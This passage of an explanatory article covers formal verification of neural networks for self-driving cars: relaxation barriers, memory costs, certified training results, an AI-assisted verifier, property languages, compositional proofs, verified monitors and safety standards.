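
a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
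b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
margin = 2.5 − a − b

The sum a + b never exceeds 2, so the margin is always at least 0.5. The input of each ReLU lies between −2 and 2, and the triangles give these upper lines:

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2) / 2
b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2) / 2

Together they allow a + b to reach x₁ + 2, which is 3 when x₁ = 1. The guaranteed margin is then −0.5, so the proof fails. Adjusting the slopes can't help, because only the lower lines have adjustable slopes and this margin depends only on the upper ones.

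The remedy is to use the separate inputs instead of just their sum. Since x₁ is at most 1, a can't exceed 1 + x₂, and for the same reason b can't exceed 1 − x₂. These limits add up to 2, so the proof succeeds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on inequalities of this kind and reports that its fast version beats the strongest possible triangle method. A neuron with many inputs has a very large number of such inequalities, and the verifier has to search for the few that are useful.

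Splitting also gets past the barrier, because a ReLU whose input has a known sign needs no triangle. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, which never splits, produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that simple bounds could prove.

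The barrier therefore limits one class of methods rather than verification as a whole, but it matters more for large networks. For an input between l and u, the height of the triangle above the ReLU is largest at zero, where it is u|l| / (u + |l|). Doubling the range from ±1 to ±2 doubles this error from 0.5 to 1, and the wider output widens the ranges in the next layer. A deep network has more of these errors, which the verifier has to correct by splitting or by searching for extra inequalities.

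### Memory

The backward pass gives every neuron one weight for each varying input. For one million neurons and a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, which has 12,288 values, there are 12.3 billion weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 49 GB, twice the memory of the largest graphics card in the competition. Eight colour pictures of 1280 by 960 pixels, roughly what a Tesla's cameras could supply at one instant, have 29.5 million values. The same million neurons would then need about 118 TB, the memory of nearly 5,000 such cards.

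Verifiers don't store this whole matrix, because they need only each neuron's lower and upper limits. They can compute a batch of rows, reduce each row to its two limits and delete it. With 29.5 million inputs, one row takes 118 MB and a 24 GB card holds about 200 of them, so a million neurons take 5,000 batches. This is slow, because computing a row takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the network up to that neuron. If that is 10 billion operations, a million rows take 10¹⁶, or about 17 minutes on a card that performs 10 trillion per second. A hundred rounds of slope adjustment would take more than a day.

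Convolutions save more memory. A neuron in the first layer that reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 nonzero weights, so a million such neurons need 108 MB instead of 118 TB. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of nnenum improved its handling of convolutions in 2026 for this reason. But the patch of pixels that affects a neuron grows with every layer, and after a fully connected layer or an attention step over all cameras, every neuron depends on every pixel.

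A verifier can also skip neurons that fast bounds already prove stable, but this works well only at small radii. It can instead use plain intervals for the inner layers, which need no matrix but give much looser bounds. During branch and bound, it can compute the inner bounds once and reuse them in every case. They remain valid but don't account for what the splits have ruled out.

Even with such savings, tools run out of memory on fairly small networks. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on residual networks of increasing depth with a 24 GB card. Both tools ran out of memory on networks with more than nine residual blocks. The twelve-block network has 627,000 neurons but only 230,000 parameters. A full matrix for its 3,072 inputs would take under 8 GB, so the tools must also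 be storing other data.

### What certified training costs

Certified training reduces all three problems because it produces networks whose simple bounds are already tight. The table gives the results for the six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained for the 2026 competition, which made up α,β-CROWN's 60,000-instance run. The figures come from Ladner and colleagues and are shares of the 10,000 test pictures for each network. The last column is the share labelled correctly minus the shares proved and undecided.

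| Pictures and radius | Network | Labelled correctly | Proved | Undecided | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
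| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

At a radius of 8/255, verifiers are no longer the main limit. They leave only 1.3 percent of the pictures undecided, so a perfect verifier could raise the share proved from 35.5 to at most 36.8 percent. The rest of the shortfall comes from the networks, which mislabel more than 40 percent of the pictures and can be made to mislabel another 20 percent by changes within that radius. Networks trained without regard to verification label well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

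At 2/255 the verifier does limit how much can be proved. The wide network has a lower share of proofs than the standard one but may be more robust. If every undecided property turned out to be true, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent. Widening the network more than doubled the number of undecided images, and a developer who chose by the share proved would pick the standard network partly because it is easier to check.

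At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 undecided checks used nearly 35 days of machine time. Kaulen argues that better training is of limited practical use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing. A carmaker would need computing for both training and verification, on images several hundred times as large.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck is a strong sign that verifiers are becoming easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. In 2026 it came second in both tracks of the competition, scoring 2,278.6 points in the regular track to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It settled 3,108 regular instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and lost no points for wrong answers.

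Vibecheck combines methods from earlier tools, including slope optimisation, star sets and exact solvers, with a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics cards that its developers call "maybe new". It matched the best existing tools but did not make a new class of networks verifiable. The result suggests that a small team can now assemble known methods quickly. A carmaker could perhaps have a verifier for its own layers and chips within months, which would remove obstacles such as unsupported layer types. The verifier would still need tighter bounds for attention, and finding them is more a mathematical problem than a programming one.

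Code written this quickly also has to be sound. Agate, another newcomer, received 955 wrong results in 2026 because of a late bug in the step that writes out counterexamples. That bug was easy to notice because the organisers run every counterexample. A bug that produces false proofs is harder to catch, so machine-checkable proofs become more valuable as AI tools write more verifiers.

### A richer language for properties

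VNN-LIB 2.0, the property language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express several conditions that matter for cars. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone checking two networks together had to merge their files first. Roy and colleagues point out that developers don't deploy the merged file, and that the verifier can't share bounds between two copies of the same network.

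In version 2.0 a query can declare several networks, refer to hidden layers and state that two networks are identical or have the same structure. openpilot's vision and steering networks could therefore appear in one query as separate files. A carmaker could also compare a new version of a network with the old one:

for all allowed x: |f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ δ

This property requires only that an update change the steering by no more than δ within the chosen set of pictures. An engineer can write that condition down today without defining a pedestrian. Its weakness is that it carries over the old version's mistakes.

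Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version in the new language, and the tools could read most of them. In this language, a query can specify the type of number a network uses, such as 32-bit floating point, so a proof about exact real numbers can no longer be mistaken for a proof about rounded ones. ONNX itself still lacks formal definitions. A working group has been developing them for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date.

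Checking the actual code is a further step that works only at a much smaller scale. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight software verifiers on 912 problems in plain C. Its largest complete networks have 170,000 parameters, fewer than PilotNet had in 2016.

### Fewer free inputs

If only the brightness of the whole scene may vary, the network effectively has one input. The backward pass for a million neurons then needs 4 MB, instead of the 118 TB it needs when every pixel value from eight cameras may vary independently. The verifier can also split the input ranges, as it does for the lattice networks, but cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10 billion for ten inputs.

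This is the most practical way to apply today's tools to a full-size network, and it can cover changes that happen on real roads, such as brightness, contrast, camera angle or the position of a car ahead. The proof covers only the changes that the few numbers describe, so a network with a proof for all brightness levels could still fail when a shadow darkens half the picture.

### Proofs of parts, joined together

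Duong and colleagues avoid the memory limit by cutting the network into consecutive parts. If one part turns every allowed input into values within certain bounds, and the next part turns every set of values within those bounds into a correct output, then the whole network is correct. The verifier checks one part at a time and carries only those bounds from one part to the next.

It is hard to find limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. The program CoVeNN first uses a verifier to compute safe but loose limits. It then searches for the range the values actually reach, chooses limits in between, and tries to prove them. In an example from the paper, two values at the cut have safe limits of ±5 and ±10, while the search finds only values up to ±2 and ±4. The program tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier can confirm only ±4 and ±7, but these are tight enough to prove the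 final property.

In the version that Duong and colleagues submitted for review, CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT and 11 for α,β-CROWN on their own. The largest network has 110 layers and about a million neurons, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties after cutting it into three parts. Forty-two of the 140 properties were not settled by any tool. CoVeNN can't report counterexamples, so some of those 42 may be false.

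The limits at a cut treat each value separately and lose the relations between them, which is how plain intervals failed in the earlier example with scores A and B. Each additional cut loses more of these relations. The networks also had at most 706,000 parameters, and the residual ones took small CIFAR-10 pictures as input. The result shows that a verifier need not run out of memory at a million neurons, but it doesn't show that the method works for a car's cameras.

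openpilot has a natural place for a cut, between the vision network and the steering network. Each set of features there has about 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the pictures have pixels. The features mean nothing to a human, but for this purpose they don't need to. The verifier would only have to prove that the features stay within some limits when the pictures change slightly, and that the steering stays within its tolerance for all features within those limits.

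The same reasoning can connect a network to the rest of the car. A car that travels at 15 metres per second, reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 26.25 metres to stop. If the network may overestimate distances by up to 10 percent, the control software must brake once the reported distance to a stopped car falls to 28.9 metres. Engineers can prove with ordinary methods that the car will then stop in time, provided the network reports every stopped car with a distance error of at most 10 percent.

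*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this division for autonomous systems and names the choice of suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Few researchers have put it into practice. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) identifies only one earlier attempt to derive a network's specification from a safety property of the whole system and build the proof from there. In a car, the unproved half would be the hard one, because nobody can write "every stopped car" as a formula over pixels.

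### A small verified monitor beside a large model

A carmaker can leave the large model unverified and add a small, verified monitor that can override it. The stopping calculation above would work as one, taking a distance and a speed, perhaps from radar, and braking when the remaining distance is too short. Even if the monitor were a small neural network, today's tools could probably verify it, since they settle all the five-input ACAS Xu instances.

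The monitor's proof depends on its input. If the distance comes from the large model, any car the model misses is also missing from the monitor's input. A separate radar avoids this, but then the proof relies on the radar, which can miss an object or mistake a metal sign above the road for a stopped car. Braking for every such echo is dangerous, but a monitor that ignores echoes from stationary objects will also ignore the stopped cars it was meant to brake for.

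The competition's sentence classifiers show the same dependence. Their designers suggest using small verified networks as filters in front of larger language systems. But a large language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. If the large model places a harmful sentence in the wrong region, the filter lets it through even though its proof still holds.

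Limits on outputs, like those in openpilot's microcontroller, are easier to prove. A verifier could prove them for a model of any size because the proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. But these limits can't make up for a failure to act.

### How far statistics can go

Conformal prediction works with networks of any size, but it needs more samples as the allowed failure rate falls. Limiting failures to one per 1,000 hours of driving at 36 frames per second requires a failure rate below about 8 in a billion frames. Even if no sample failed, reaching 99.7 percent confidence would take about 750 million runs of the network for each picture, or 87 days at 10 milliseconds per run. The result would still cover only random changes to that one picture. The calculation also assumes that failures in successive frames are independent, which they are not.

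### Whether cars need such proofs

Carmakers can meet safety standards without formally verifying their perception models. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even though no part has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene in low sun. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The maker has to reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence comes from analysis, simulation, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after sale.

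ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements for the component, suitable training and test data, verification and validation, and a documented argument that this evidence shows the component is safe enough. Neither document requires a formal proof of a neural network.

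A proof can be one piece of evidence in such an argument if the requirement is written as a formula, such as a distance error below 10 percent for a car ahead. Local robustness helps less with the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, because it starts from an image that somebody has already recorded.

People who develop verification methods tend to see proofs as necessary. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues write in their slides, "Testing isn't enough, we need formal proofs of safety", and give autonomous driving as an example. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* also holds that developers must prove a network component correct before using it in a safety-critical system. No car now on the road with a neural network for perception meets that standard.

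The aircraft industry comes closer to this position. In its description of a benchmark for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, Collins Aerospace expects certification authorities to require high-assurance methods for machine learning in safety-critical functions. But the benchmark's networks have at most 262,000 parameters and 800 varying inputs, and the inputs are sensor measurements, so an engineer can directly write a rule such as "more wear must not increase the estimated remaining life".

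In public, carmakers have mostly relied on evidence other than formal verification. Tesla publishes collision rates, and comma.ai reports simulator and road tests. Changan's engineers did go to the verification competition in 2022, to ask for benchmarks closer to driving. The crashes into stopped vehicles that prompted the openpilot investigation suggest that robustness to faint noise is not the most urgent property to verify.

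Proofs have an advantage over crash statistics because a verifier can check a new network before anyone drives with it, while the statistics cover only software that has already been driven. Tesla's October 2026 figures, for example, include no miles with version 15, which reached customers in November, and every further update raises the same problem. For now, verification would be limited to checking properties with few free inputs, comparing a network with its previous version, and checking the small components that can override the large one.
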